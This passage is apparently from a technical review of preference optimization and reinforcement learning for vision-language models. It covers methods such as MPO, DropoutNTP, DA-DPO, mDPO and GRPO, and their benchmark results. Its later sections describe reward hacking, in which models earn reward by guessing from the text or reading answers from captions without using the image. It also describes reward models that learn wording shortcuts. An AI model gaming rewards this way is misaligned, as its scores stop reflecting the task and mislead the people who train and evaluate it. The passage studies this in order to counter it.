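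When a question has a known answer, the model writes up to 32 solutions, and a program compares the last line of each with the reference answer. If the question is how many people are in a boat and the reference answer is "two", solutions that end in "two" can become chosen answers, and those that end in "three" or give no clear answer can become rejected ones. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution that misses the rower and counts a television as a person could still be marked correct. The team left out general visual questions and documents because a program might reject a correct answer whose wording differs from the reference, as happened with "Tuesday to Thursday" and "T-Th".

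For questions without a known answer, the team used Dropout Next-Token Prediction (DropoutNTP). The model answers normally, a program deletes the second half of the answer, and a model finishes it without access to the image. The original answer is chosen and the version with the blind ending is rejected. A blind ending to the boat description might well include fishing poles but would probably not include a television. The original can contain errors, as long as the blind ending has more than the ending it replaces.

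That assumption is usually safe, but the difference between the two answers can be slight. In one of the team's examples, someone asks where a woman in a picture is. Both answers share a first half, which says she is in a public park. The original then describes the bench, while the blind ending makes general remarks about benches and people in the background. This pair usefully teaches the student to be specific, but it contains no obvious false statement to avoid.

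MMPR has about 2.5 million pairs sorted by whether the final answer is correct, and 750,000 in which the rejected answer's ending was written without access to the image. In the second group, the chosen answers average 211 tokens and the rejected ones 171, so length alone partly predicts which answer was chosen. Reward models trained on manufactured errors can learn to recognise them by wording alone.

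### The MPO loss and what it adds

The team found that plain DPO on large preference datasets made models repeat themselves and reason badly. DPO can widen the gap between two answers even as the chosen one becomes less probable, so mixed preference optimization (MPO) adds two more terms. Writing $r(y)$ for $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for one pair is

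$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_q + \mathcal{L}_g$$

$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - \delta\big) - \log \sigma\big(\delta - r(y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the ordinary DPO loss. The quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ treats each answer separately, pushing the chosen answer's score above $\delta$, a running average of earlier scores, and the rejected answer's score below it. The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the chosen answer, divided by that answer's length $|y_w|$ in tokens.

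In an experiment on M3CoT, a test of step-by-step reasoning about images, DPO alone scored 72.7. Adding the generation loss raised the score to 78.9, and adding the quality loss instead raised it to 78.5. Combining all three scored 79.1, so either loss alone provides most of the improvement and using both adds little.

The team also trained InternVL2-8B on MMPR's chosen answers alone, which separates the effect of imitation from the effect of comparison. All these scores are for step-by-step answers:

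| InternVL2-8B | M3CoT | MathVista | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.0 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 82.9 |
| Supervised, chosen answers only | 67.8 | 64.2 | 53.8 | 84.0 |
| MPO | 79.2 | 67.0 | 56.2 | 88.1 |

Imitation alone accounts for 7.4 points of MPO's 10.2-point gain on MathVista. Learning from comparisons contributes much more on M3CoT and POPE. Of the three benchmarks, M3CoT gives the weakest evidence of performance on unfamiliar problems, because MMPR includes pairs made from M3CoT questions.

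Before MPO training, step-by-step reasoning lowered the model's MathVista score from 58.3 to 56.8. After training, step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 64.5 to 67.0, close to the original 76-billion-parameter InternVL2's 67.5. MPO also improved that larger model, from 67.5 to 70.9 on MathVista and from 58.3 to 64.4 on MMMU.

Wang and colleagues also compared the different ways of making a worse answer. They took the requests and chosen answers from RLAIF-V, the method that checks one claim at a time, and changed only the rejected answers. The table gives the percentage of InternVL2-8B's answers with hallucinations on two tests:

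| Source of the rejected answers | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.4 | 40.6 |
| POVID | 10.5 | 38.5 |
| STIC | 9.4 | 37.5 |
| SeVa | 9.1 | 39.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3 | 32.3 |
| DropoutNTP | 7.6 | 31.3 |

DropoutNTP did about as well as RLAIF-V with a little over half the tokens per pair. It led on MMHal-Bench by only one answer out of 96. The team attributes DropoutNTP's advantage over STIC and SeVa to the fact that VLMs rarely see corrupted images in training and respond to them very badly, but have plenty of experience with text alone. An ending that a VLM writes without seeing the image is therefore a more believable mistake.

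The position of the cut also matters. Deleting only the last quarter left the two answers too similar, and the Object HalBench hallucination rate rose to 11.6%. Deleting the last three quarters made the difference too obvious, and the rate was 9.3%. This is a fairly close comparison of rejected answers, but not a full test of POVID or STIC, which also have their own chosen answers and training procedures.

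### When the student scores its own sentences

*Calibrated Self-Rewarding* training (CSR) returns to scoring answers, but the student supplies much of the score. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024), the student writes its answer sentence by sentence, keeping several candidates. The student's language model gives each sentence an initial score, which is adjusted by a measure of the sentence's relevance to the image. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. After DPO, the process repeats with the updated student.

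This scoring is circular: without the image adjustment, a student that strongly associates boats with fishing would give the fishing poles a high score, train on them as a good answer, and mention them more readily in the next round. When OmniLMM judged its own answers in RLAIF-V, it at least had to check each claim against the image. In CSR, only the relevance measure can correct this bias, and only if it is sensitive enough. A sentence about fishing in a boat may score as quite relevant to a picture of a boat, even if no one in it is fishing.

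STIC and SeVa have a milder version of the problem, since the student's normal answer is always the preferred one. Yang and colleagues point out that even with a good external judge, two answers from the same student can share a mistake. If both wrongly mention fishing poles, the student can't learn from either what it should have written. They suggest that this is why RLAIF-V needs a lot of data and several rounds of training.

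### Pairs that are too easy

A rejected answer that describes the standing man as sitting is much harder to spot than an easy one that puts the two men in a kitchen, and it is more useful to a student that already recognises boats. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in difficulty with 180,000 pairs from an earlier project, whose rejected answers came from weakened images and inserted errors. They set aside a tenth of the pairs and tracked the student's scores on them during DPO. The gap in scores between chosen and rejected answers grew quickly for easy pairs but lagged for hard ones.

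They estimated difficulty with two existing models. CLIP, an image-text encoder, measures how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one does. LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how much more probable it finds the chosen answer. A large difference means an easy pair. The team converts each difference to a value between 0 and 1, according to where it falls in the dataset, and averages the two, with more weight for whichever model picks the chosen answer more often. Adding 1 gives a multiplier $\hat\beta$ between 1 and 2, which goes into the DPO loss:

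$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big)$$

Because easy pairs get the larger multiplier, they affect the student most at the start of training but soon have less effect than the harder pairs. If $m$ is the margin inside the square brackets, each pair's gradient is scaled by $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta m)$. At the start $m$ is 0, and this factor is twice as large for the easiest pairs as for the hardest. As the margin grows, the factor shrinks faster for the easy pairs. At a margin of 2, it is about 0.04 for the easiest pairs and 0.12 for the hardest.

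The team compared this with ordinary DPO on several models. The AMBER score here is the percentage of answers with hallucinations (lower is better), and SEED-Bench is a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model | AMBER | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| With DPO | 35.7 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| With DA-DPO | 28.0 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
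| With DPO | 59.0 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| With DA-DPO | 51.8 | 59.2 | 75.6 |

DA-DPO reduced hallucination more than DPO and avoided most of the damage to general ability. The gap for LLaVA-1.5-7B may be overstated, because the DPO result comes from weights released by the earlier project, and other training details may differ. The LLaVA-OneVision results show the same pattern with smaller differences. When trained on LLaVA-RLHF's human labels, DA-DPO also had a lower AMBER rate than DPO (27.6% versus 33.7%), so the imbalance isn't limited to synthetic pairs.

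Deleting easy pairs did not work as well. With 10%, 25% or 50% of them removed, SEED-Bench scores were only 50 to 52. Training on the hardest pairs alone is also a problem, since some are hard only because the "rejected" answer is right. Qiu and colleagues ranked pairs by difficulty using CLIP and trained on one quarter of the data at a time. After training on the hardest quarter, 41.3% of descriptions contained invented objects, compared with 52.7% for the easiest. With LLaVA's ranking there was no steady trend, and the second-hardest quarter did best. Difficulty seems worth taking into account, but these estimates of it are rough.

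### Chosen answers the student would never write

Reinforcement learning researchers call data on-policy if it comes from the model in training. Yang and colleagues use a looser definition: an answer is on-policy if the student had a reasonable chance of writing it before DPO, and off-policy if that chance was close to zero. GPT-4V's damaged answers in POVID and corrections written by an expert are usually off-policy. The RLAIF-V team's experiment with human-corrected answers had already suggested that it matters whether data is on-policy.

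The DPO loss helps explain why. Suppose the student's usual description of the boat has a log probability of about −50, and an expert's version has one of −200. If training raises the expert's version to −170, its log ratio is +30. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no change to the rejected answer, the margin is 3, and the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.05. Learning from this pair has almost stopped, even though the student is still extremely unlikely to write anything like the expert's answer.

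Yang and colleagues checked this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Ordinary DPO barely changed how probable the student found them. The team's remedy, On-Policy Alignment (OPA-DPO), is to make the corrections familiar first:

1. The student answers a request about an image.
2. GPT-4V compares the answer with the image and a reference answer, and corrects any errors with as few changes as possible.
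3. The student learns from both the corrected and the reference answers, through ordinary supervised training.
4. DPO starts from this updated student, with the original answer as the rejected one.

Their DPO stage also includes pairs in which the answer stays the same but one copy of the image has 30% of its pixels hidden, so that the student learns to rely on the picture. An extra term, similar in purpose to MPO's quality loss, keeps the chosen answers from becoming less probable.

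The full method used 4,800 examples. Yang and colleagues also tested its stages separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | AMBER: answers with hallucinations | Descriptions with an invented object | AMBER: share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 51.6 |
| Supervised stage only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 52.8 |
| DPO stage only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 48.0 |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 13.0 | 47.9 |
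| RLAIF-V | 16.2 | 16.0 | 50.4 |

The paper's theory implies that a student can never learn a strictly off-policy answer through DPO. In practice, DPO without the supervised stage still cut the AMBER rate by about a third, perhaps because it made the student's own errors less likely even if it didn't teach the corrections. Supervised training alone did about as much, and using both stages halved the rate again. The supervised stage mattered even more for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose AMBER rate was 12.8% with it and 27.5% without it.

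OPA-DPO's descriptions also mention fewer of the objects in each picture, and the model's POPE accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered "yes" less often. On MMHal-Bench, 45% of its answers still contained hallucinations, compared with 38% for RLAIF-V. The method also still relies on a judge, because GPT-4V has to find the errors before it can correct them, and RLAIF-V's judge had already chosen the 4,800 reference answers.

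## Feedback that can be satisfied without looking at the image

Every preference pair comes with an image, but a model can often identify the preferred answer from the text of the two answers alone. If most errors in the dataset are extra objects, and only one of two descriptions of a boat mentions fishing poles, that mention is probably an error. A model that learns this pattern, known as a text-only shortcut, predicts the training labels correctly without using the image. It then does badly on answers with other kinds of error.

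### Reward models that score the wording

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how much reward models depend on such shortcuts. They used three datasets with labels from different sources. In VLFeedback GPT-4V scored the answers, in POVID it inserted errors into good answers, and in RLHF-V people corrected a model's errors. The team turned InternVL2-8B into a separate reward model for each dataset. They then tested each one on held-out pairs from all three, with these accuracies in per cent:

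| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own datasets but 68.1% on the other two, where guessing would give 50%. The POVID model made no mistakes on POVID and did no better than chance on RLHF-V.

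The team then removed the images from training, testing or both, and tested each model on its own dataset:

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Reward models that never received an image lost only 1.2 points on average. The models in the last row are more worrying, because they had images throughout training and still lost only 2.8 points without them.

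High accuracy without images can be legitimate, because a rambling answer is worse than a clear one whatever the image shows, and a reward model should score it lower. But the text-only models did badly on the other datasets, so much of what they had learned was specific to one dataset's wording.

People wrote the corrections in RLHF-V, but a text-only model picked the right answer 85.5% of the time. So the shortcut exists in human-written data as well as synthetic data.

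Dataset size matters little. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000, average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%. The model trained on POVID's 16,000 instructions scored 53.9%. VLFeedback's answers come from a dozen models, so no single habit of wording separates good answers from bad ones as reliably as in POVID.

### Why inserted errors are easy to spot

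The mistakes that GPT-4V added for POVID often have little to do with the question. Suppose the question is how many men are in the boat, the original answer is "two", and the answer with the added mistake is "two, beside a pile of fishing poles". A reward model can learn to reject the answer with the unrequested detail without counting the men or checking the image for poles.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in a real POVID pair. When they tested it by slightly rewording both answers, neither the ordinary reward model nor the text-only one scored the correct answer higher.

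Answer length explains only part of the problem. The chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A rule based on length alone could therefore get at most about 68% right on any of them, far below the text-only models' scores. On test pairs selected so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, because balancing length doesn't remove stray details or turns of phrase. Removing every such pattern by hand is hardly practical, since many are too subtle for people to notice.

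### Measuring dependence on the shortcut

To measure how far a reward model relies on wording, the team trained a text-only copy on the same data and ran it on another dataset's test pairs. Its results divide the pairs into those where the wording pattern still works and those where it fails. The team's measure, Shortcut-Failure Degradation, is the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

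Take an invented test of 200 pairs, of which the text-only model gets 120 right and 80 wrong:

| Text-only model | Pairs | Ordinary model right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Wrong | 80 | 40 | 50% |

The ordinary model is only guessing on the pairs where wording doesn't help, although its overall accuracy of 74% looks acceptable. Its degradation is 90 − 50 = 40 points.

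That is close to what Li and colleagues found. Across the six combinations of a training set and a test set from another dataset, the degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Some of this gap may arise because pairs that a text-only model gets wrong are also harder for a model that uses the image properly, but an average of almost 40 points is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

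### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

The team's remedy uses the text-only model to find the pairs where wording is not enough:

1. Two identical reward models start training on the same pairs, one with images and one without.
2. For each pair, the program computes both models' ordinary reward-model losses, $\mathcal{L}$ with the image and $\mathcal{L}_t$ without it.
3. It multiplies the image model's loss by a weight, $w = \mathcal{L}_t / (\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t)$.
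4. After training, the developers discard the text-only model, so scoring an answer costs no more than before.

The program treats $w$ as a fixed number when it updates the models, so neither can lower its loss by manipulating the weight. Here is how the weight works for three invented pairs, where the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's:

| Pair | Text-only margin | $\mathcal{L}_t$ | Image model's margin | $\mathcal{L}$ | Weight |
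|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording gives the answer away | 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Wording misleads | −1 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Both models are wrong | −1 | 1.31 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.50 |

The pair with misleading wording gets about six times the weight of the easy one. The last row matters because both models may disagree with a label that is wrong, like GPT-4V's verdict on the clock it missed. Such a pair gets a medium weight instead of the highest, but the bad label still has considerable influence.

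With this weighting, average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gain matters more than the loss because a reward model in use has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. The method also improved reward models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, by 6.4 and 6.8 points respectively. Supplying the image in finer detail improved accuracy somewhat but barely reduced the dependence on wording.

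Li and colleagues also had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question, used a reward model to pick the best one, and had GPT-4o grade it. Selecting with the ordinary RLHF-V reward model lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 (without selection) to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. For VLFeedback, which had the weakest shortcut, reweighting only improved the score from 49.0 to 50.2.

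### The same fault in DPO

DPO learns from the same pairs as a reward model and can pick up the same shortcut. To see how, split the request $x$ into a question $q$ and an image $v$, so that an answer's DPO score becomes $r(y \mid v, q)$. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, divide such a score into a part that doesn't depend on the details of the image and a part that does. Call them $a$ and $b$. The margin between the two answers is then

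$$\big[a(y_w, q) - a(y_l, q)\big] + \big[b(y_w, v, q) - b(y_l, v, q)\big]$$

DPO only requires the total to grow, so if the wording alone reveals which answer was chosen, training can increase the first bracketed term and leave the second at zero. *P²-DPO* (2026) makes the related argument that pairs produced by correcting an answer afterwards give only a weak training signal to the parts of the model that handle the image.

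*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open VLM, on 10,000 of the preference pairs collected for Silkie, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have done slightly better. One small model and 96 questions are limited evidence, but if DPO was teaching the model to check answers against the images, including them should have improved the score.

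Their remedy adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and only the image changes. With $v'$ as the altered image, the extra loss term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v', q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v', q)}\right)$$

The wording part $a(y_w, q)$ appears on both sides and cancels, so the student can lower this loss only by making the answer more probable with the real image than with the altered one. For $v'$, the team used a random crop covering less than a fifth of the picture. They added this term to the ordinary DPO loss, along with an anchor term, $-\log \sigma(r(y_w \mid v, q))$, which discourages training from lowering the chosen answer's probability.

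In the results below, higher is better in the first and last columns and lower is better in the other two.

| Model | MMHal-Bench | Descriptions with an invented object | AMBER: answers with hallucinations | AMBER: objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| With DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| With mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
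| With DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| With mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Most of Bunny's improvement came from the image comparison. Its MMHal-Bench score was 2.36 without that term and 2.50 without the anchor. About half of mDPO's overall lead over DPO came from the 12 questions with a false premise, such as a question about an object that isn't in the picture. On those questions, the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. This is the skill one would hope to improve, since a model has to use the picture to reject a false premise about it. But Bunny's descriptions also covered fewer objects, so it avoided some errors by saying less.

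### Choosing the second image

Image comparisons can also allow shortcuts. If the altered image differs too much from the original, the student can tell them apart without checking the detail that the answer is about. When Wang and colleagues used unrelated pictures, 40.7% of Bunny's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 27.0% when they used crops.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, make the same criticism of pictures from image generators. A generated scene usually differs from the photograph in lighting, style and background, and the student can learn to reject images with that look. Instead, they had a VLM plan one small change, such as recolouring an object, which an image editor made and a VLM then checked. This produced 19,453 closely matched image pairs, each with an answer that suits one image and contradicts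 the other.

They also object to mDPO's mathematics. The constant $Z(x)$ cancels in ordinary DPO but not when the two images differ, so the exact formula has an extra term, $\beta \log \frac{Z(v,q)}{Z(v',q)}$, which mDPO leaves out. Their method, IC-VCO, avoids this by putting both images in one request and telling the student which to use. Both answers then share the same request, so the constant cancels.

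The table shows average scores over five tests of hallucination and perception. All the trained versions used the edited images:

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 66.1 |
| mDPO | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| IC-VCO | 63.4 | 66.8 |

The differences are much smaller than in the original mDPO experiments. On LLaVA-OneVision, ordinary DPO provided most of the improvement and mDPO added almost nothing. This is a reason not to expect large gains from image comparisons on every model, though it isn't a failed replication, because the tests differ from those in the earlier work.

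Zhang and colleagues avoided altered images altogether. They work with microscope slides of tumours, where guessing from the question is a serious problem. On questions that general VLMs couldn't guess, an existing slide model called SlideChat scored 44.7% with the slide and 41.0% with a blank image. For their method, Pair-DPO, they paired real slides from different patients who had the same type of cancer and were treated at the same site, but whose pathology reports gave opposite findings. If tissue death is present on slide A and absent on slide B, "present" should be more probable on A and "absent" more probable on B:

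$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(r(y_A \mid v_A) - r(y_A \mid v_B)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(r(y_B \mid v_B) - r(y_B \mid v_A)\big)$$

The question is the same throughout, so the formula omits it. An answer that is merely common for that cancer gains nothing, because it would be equally common on both slides.

To measure the effect, they swapped one slide for the other and added up how much the probability of each answer option changed. Before this training the total was 0.072. Training only on real pairs raised it to 0.190, while an mDPO-style version, which created the second image by removing the relevant tissue from a slide, lowered it to 0.067. The team suspects that the student learned to detect the removal. Even 0.190 is a small change, with only about 9.5 percentage points of probability moving between options. A perfect reader wouldn't change its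 answer on every pair either, because a report covers the whole specimen and a slide shows only one section.

Pair-DPO, like mDPO, leaves the two constants uncancelled, but it still worked well. The choice of images evidently mattered more than the missing term. The method also transferred to ordinary photographs, using a dataset in which the same question has opposite answers for two images. Across eight VLMs, it made answers more sensitive to the image than ordinary supervised training on the same data did, but it improved accuracy on individual questions by only 0.17 to 1.65 points over that training.

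### Using the missing image to shorten reasoning

*MCPO* (Yang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison between image and no image differently, to filter individual reasoning steps. Recent VLMs often write long reasoning before they answer, and much of it repeats the question or expresses doubt. For each step, MCPO compares the average log probability of the words with the image and with all visual input set to zero. The image makes a step about a cube's position more probable, but it hardly changes the probability of a step such as "let me read the question again", which MCPO replaces with a placeholder.

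The shortened reasoning becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. After a supervised stage, the student trains on 860 such examples with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{with image}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{no image}}$$

Both terms favour the shorter reasoning. The no-image term has a small weight $\alpha$ and a gentler form, which is meant to make the chosen reasoning gain probability faster when the image is present. By contrast, mDPO requires the student to assign an answer lower probability when the visual evidence is missing.

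On MathVista, MCPO cut Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's reasoning from 1,188 tokens per answer to 362, while accuracy fell only from 72.2% to 71.4%. The evidence for the no-image term is much weaker. Average accuracy over the four tests was 59.2% with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 59.3% with the term removed, although Yang and colleagues write that $\alpha = 0.05$ gives the highest average. The difference is negligible, and these scores are no evidence that the term makes the model rely more on the image. The pruning rule also has a weakness, because a subtraction may be essential to a solution yet just as predictable without the image once earlier steps have stated the numbers.

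### What remains unsolved

Even the reweighted reward models got more than a fifth of the pairs from other datasets wrong. Reweighting can only emphasise useful pairs that a dataset already contains, and POVID has very few that a text-only model gets wrong. Closely matched images provide better pairs, but they are hard to find outside fields with standard records. Creating them by editing requires an image editor and a VLM to check the edits. Most of these experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how serious the problem is in much larger models.

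A model can also earn rewards computed from known answers without looking at the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a model that could read the answers in captions earned nearly full reward without learning the visual skill.

Tests can have the same flaw as the training data, which makes it harder to tell whether a remedy works. *ASTERISM* (2026) evaluates 23 models on questions meant to require several images. On 1,000 questions that its audit had removed as too easy to shortcut, the median model achieved 78% of the accuracy gain from seeing all the images when it saw only one. On 1,000 questions that passed, the figure was 18%.

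## Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, and how models exploit them

DPO trains a model on stored pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes new answers throughout training, and a program or another model scores each one. The scores therefore reflect the student's current mistakes, and people don't have to label anything once the reward is in place. But the student makes many thousands of attempts, and training reinforces whatever scores well, so if a poor answer can get a high score, the student will probably find it. The measured reward then goes up without the model getting better at the intended task, which is called reward hacking.

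### Learning from a group of answers

Many VLM developers use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a text-only mathematics model. Previously, the usual method was to train an extra model, typically about as large as the student, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several answers to the same request, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

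Suppose the question is how many men are in the photograph of the boat, and the student's four answers are "two", "three", "one" and "two". A program compares each with the stored answer, "two", and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group. Here the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the two wrong answers less likely. The full objective is to maximise the average, over requests, of

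$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability of token $t$ in answer $y_i$ under the current student with its probability under the version that wrote the answer. The clip limits how much one batch of answers can change the student. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token in a good answer is 1.2 times as probable as before, making it more likely brings no further benefit. The KL term penalises drift from the starting model, as it does in RLHF.

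If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that question. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is about 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. The most useful questions are therefore the ones the student gets right only some of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, so rewards of 5, −1, −1 and 5 produce the same four advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1.

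GRPO raised the DeepSeekMath model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. It also made the right answer win more often in a majority vote over many attempts, but it did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. For that model, training mostly increased how often it gave correct answers it could already find. This fits Sharma and colleagues' point that feedback can only select from what a student already produces.

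### What supplies the reward

The simplest reward, called a verifiable reward, comes from checking the final answer against a known one. Rendered charts are an inexpensive source of such answers. The check leaves little room for dispute, but it doesn't assess the reasoning behind the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a lucky hallucination can earn the same reward as a careful deduction. It says that a primary form of reward hacking in multimodal models is guessing from language while bypassing the image.

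Developers use a judge or a reward model to score open-ended descriptions. LLaVA-Critic is an open VLM that was trained on machine-written critiques to evaluate answers, and UnifiedReward uses one reward model for both image understanding and image generation. These models can score many more tasks, but they make the judging errors that reward-model benchmarks have found.

Another option is to score each step of the reasoning, as VisualPRM does for VLMs. *DeepSeekMath* explains how to use such scores in GRPO. The method normalises the step scores, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, −1 and −1, their tokens get advantages of −1, −2 and −1. The good first step gets a negative advantage because of the later errors, but the step where the reasoning went wrong gets the most negative one. In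 the DeepSeekMath experiments, this worked better than scoring only the end of the answer.

Developers can also combine these sources. Lee and colleagues had one model judge replies by comparing them with another model's answers, which makes the reward only as reliable as those two models.

### Making solved questions harder

With GRPO, the student learns nothing from questions it always gets right, so a dataset becomes less useful as the student improves. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *SynthRL*, tried to make such questions useful again by rewriting them. They started with 8,072 maths questions about images, having removed yes/no questions and made multiple-choice questions open-ended, so that guessing would rarely produce a right answer.

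1. The student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tried every question 16 times. The team selected those it got right at least 12 times.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each selected question to need deeper reasoning but keep the same answer. It received the image and the question without the answer, which made a superficial rewording less likely.
3. The student tried each new question 16 times. The team kept the question if the student reached the original answer at least four times, and at least two times fewer than before.

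This produced 3,380 harder questions. On average, the student solved the selected originals in 15.1 of 16 attempts and the new versions in 6.3. Training on the original questions raised its average over five maths tests from 52.1% to 57.0%, and adding the new ones raised it to 58.0%, a modest gain for 42% more questions. The extra point came from medium and hard test questions, where accuracy rose by 1.7 and 1.6 points, while accuracy on easy ones fell by half a point.

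The team's tests with half the original questions show how much the checking matters:

| Training questions | Average of 5 tests |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 56.5 |
| Originals and checked variants | 57.2 |
| Originals and variants checked with one attempt | 56.5 |
| Originals and variants checked by another model | 55.7 |
| Originals and unchecked variants | 55.8 |
| Checked variants in place of their originals | 56.1 |

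Training on unchecked questions made the student slightly worse than adding no new questions. Checking them with Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't help either, probably because how hard a question is for Gemini doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for the student. These differences are small, and the team reported whichever checkpoint scored best on the tests, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold.

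Wu and colleagues call the check "guaranteed", which is too strong. Suppose the original answer is 12, but the rewritten question's correct answer is 24. If the student still answers 12 on four of 16 attempts, the question passes the check with 12 as its answer. GRPO would then reward 12 and penalise 24.

### Self-play with known roles

SynthRL still needs questions with known answers. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) needs only images, because its reward comes from a game. Five copies of the student model play "Who Is the Spy?" Four are civilians, who receive a picture, and the fifth is the spy, who receives a blank image. Each player gives two clues about the picture, and the spy has to invent plausible ones based on the clues already given. The civilians then vote on who the spy is.

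The program assigned the roles, so it knows the right answer to the vote even though nobody has labelled the picture. A correct vote earns 1 point, "n/a" earns −0.5 and a wrong vote earns −1. Clues have their own reward, which depends on the votes that each player receives. If $v_s$ is the number of votes for the spy, $v_j$ the number for civilian $j$ and $\bar v$ the average number per civilian, then

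$$r_{\text{spy}} = -0.1\,(v_s - \bar v), \qquad r_j = \tfrac{0.1}{4}(v_s - \bar v) - 0.1\,(v_j - \bar v)$$

If three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for a fellow civilian, the spy gets −0.275. The wrongly accused civilian gets −0.006 and the other three get 0.094 each. The rewards for a game always add up to zero, so one side can gain only if the other loses.

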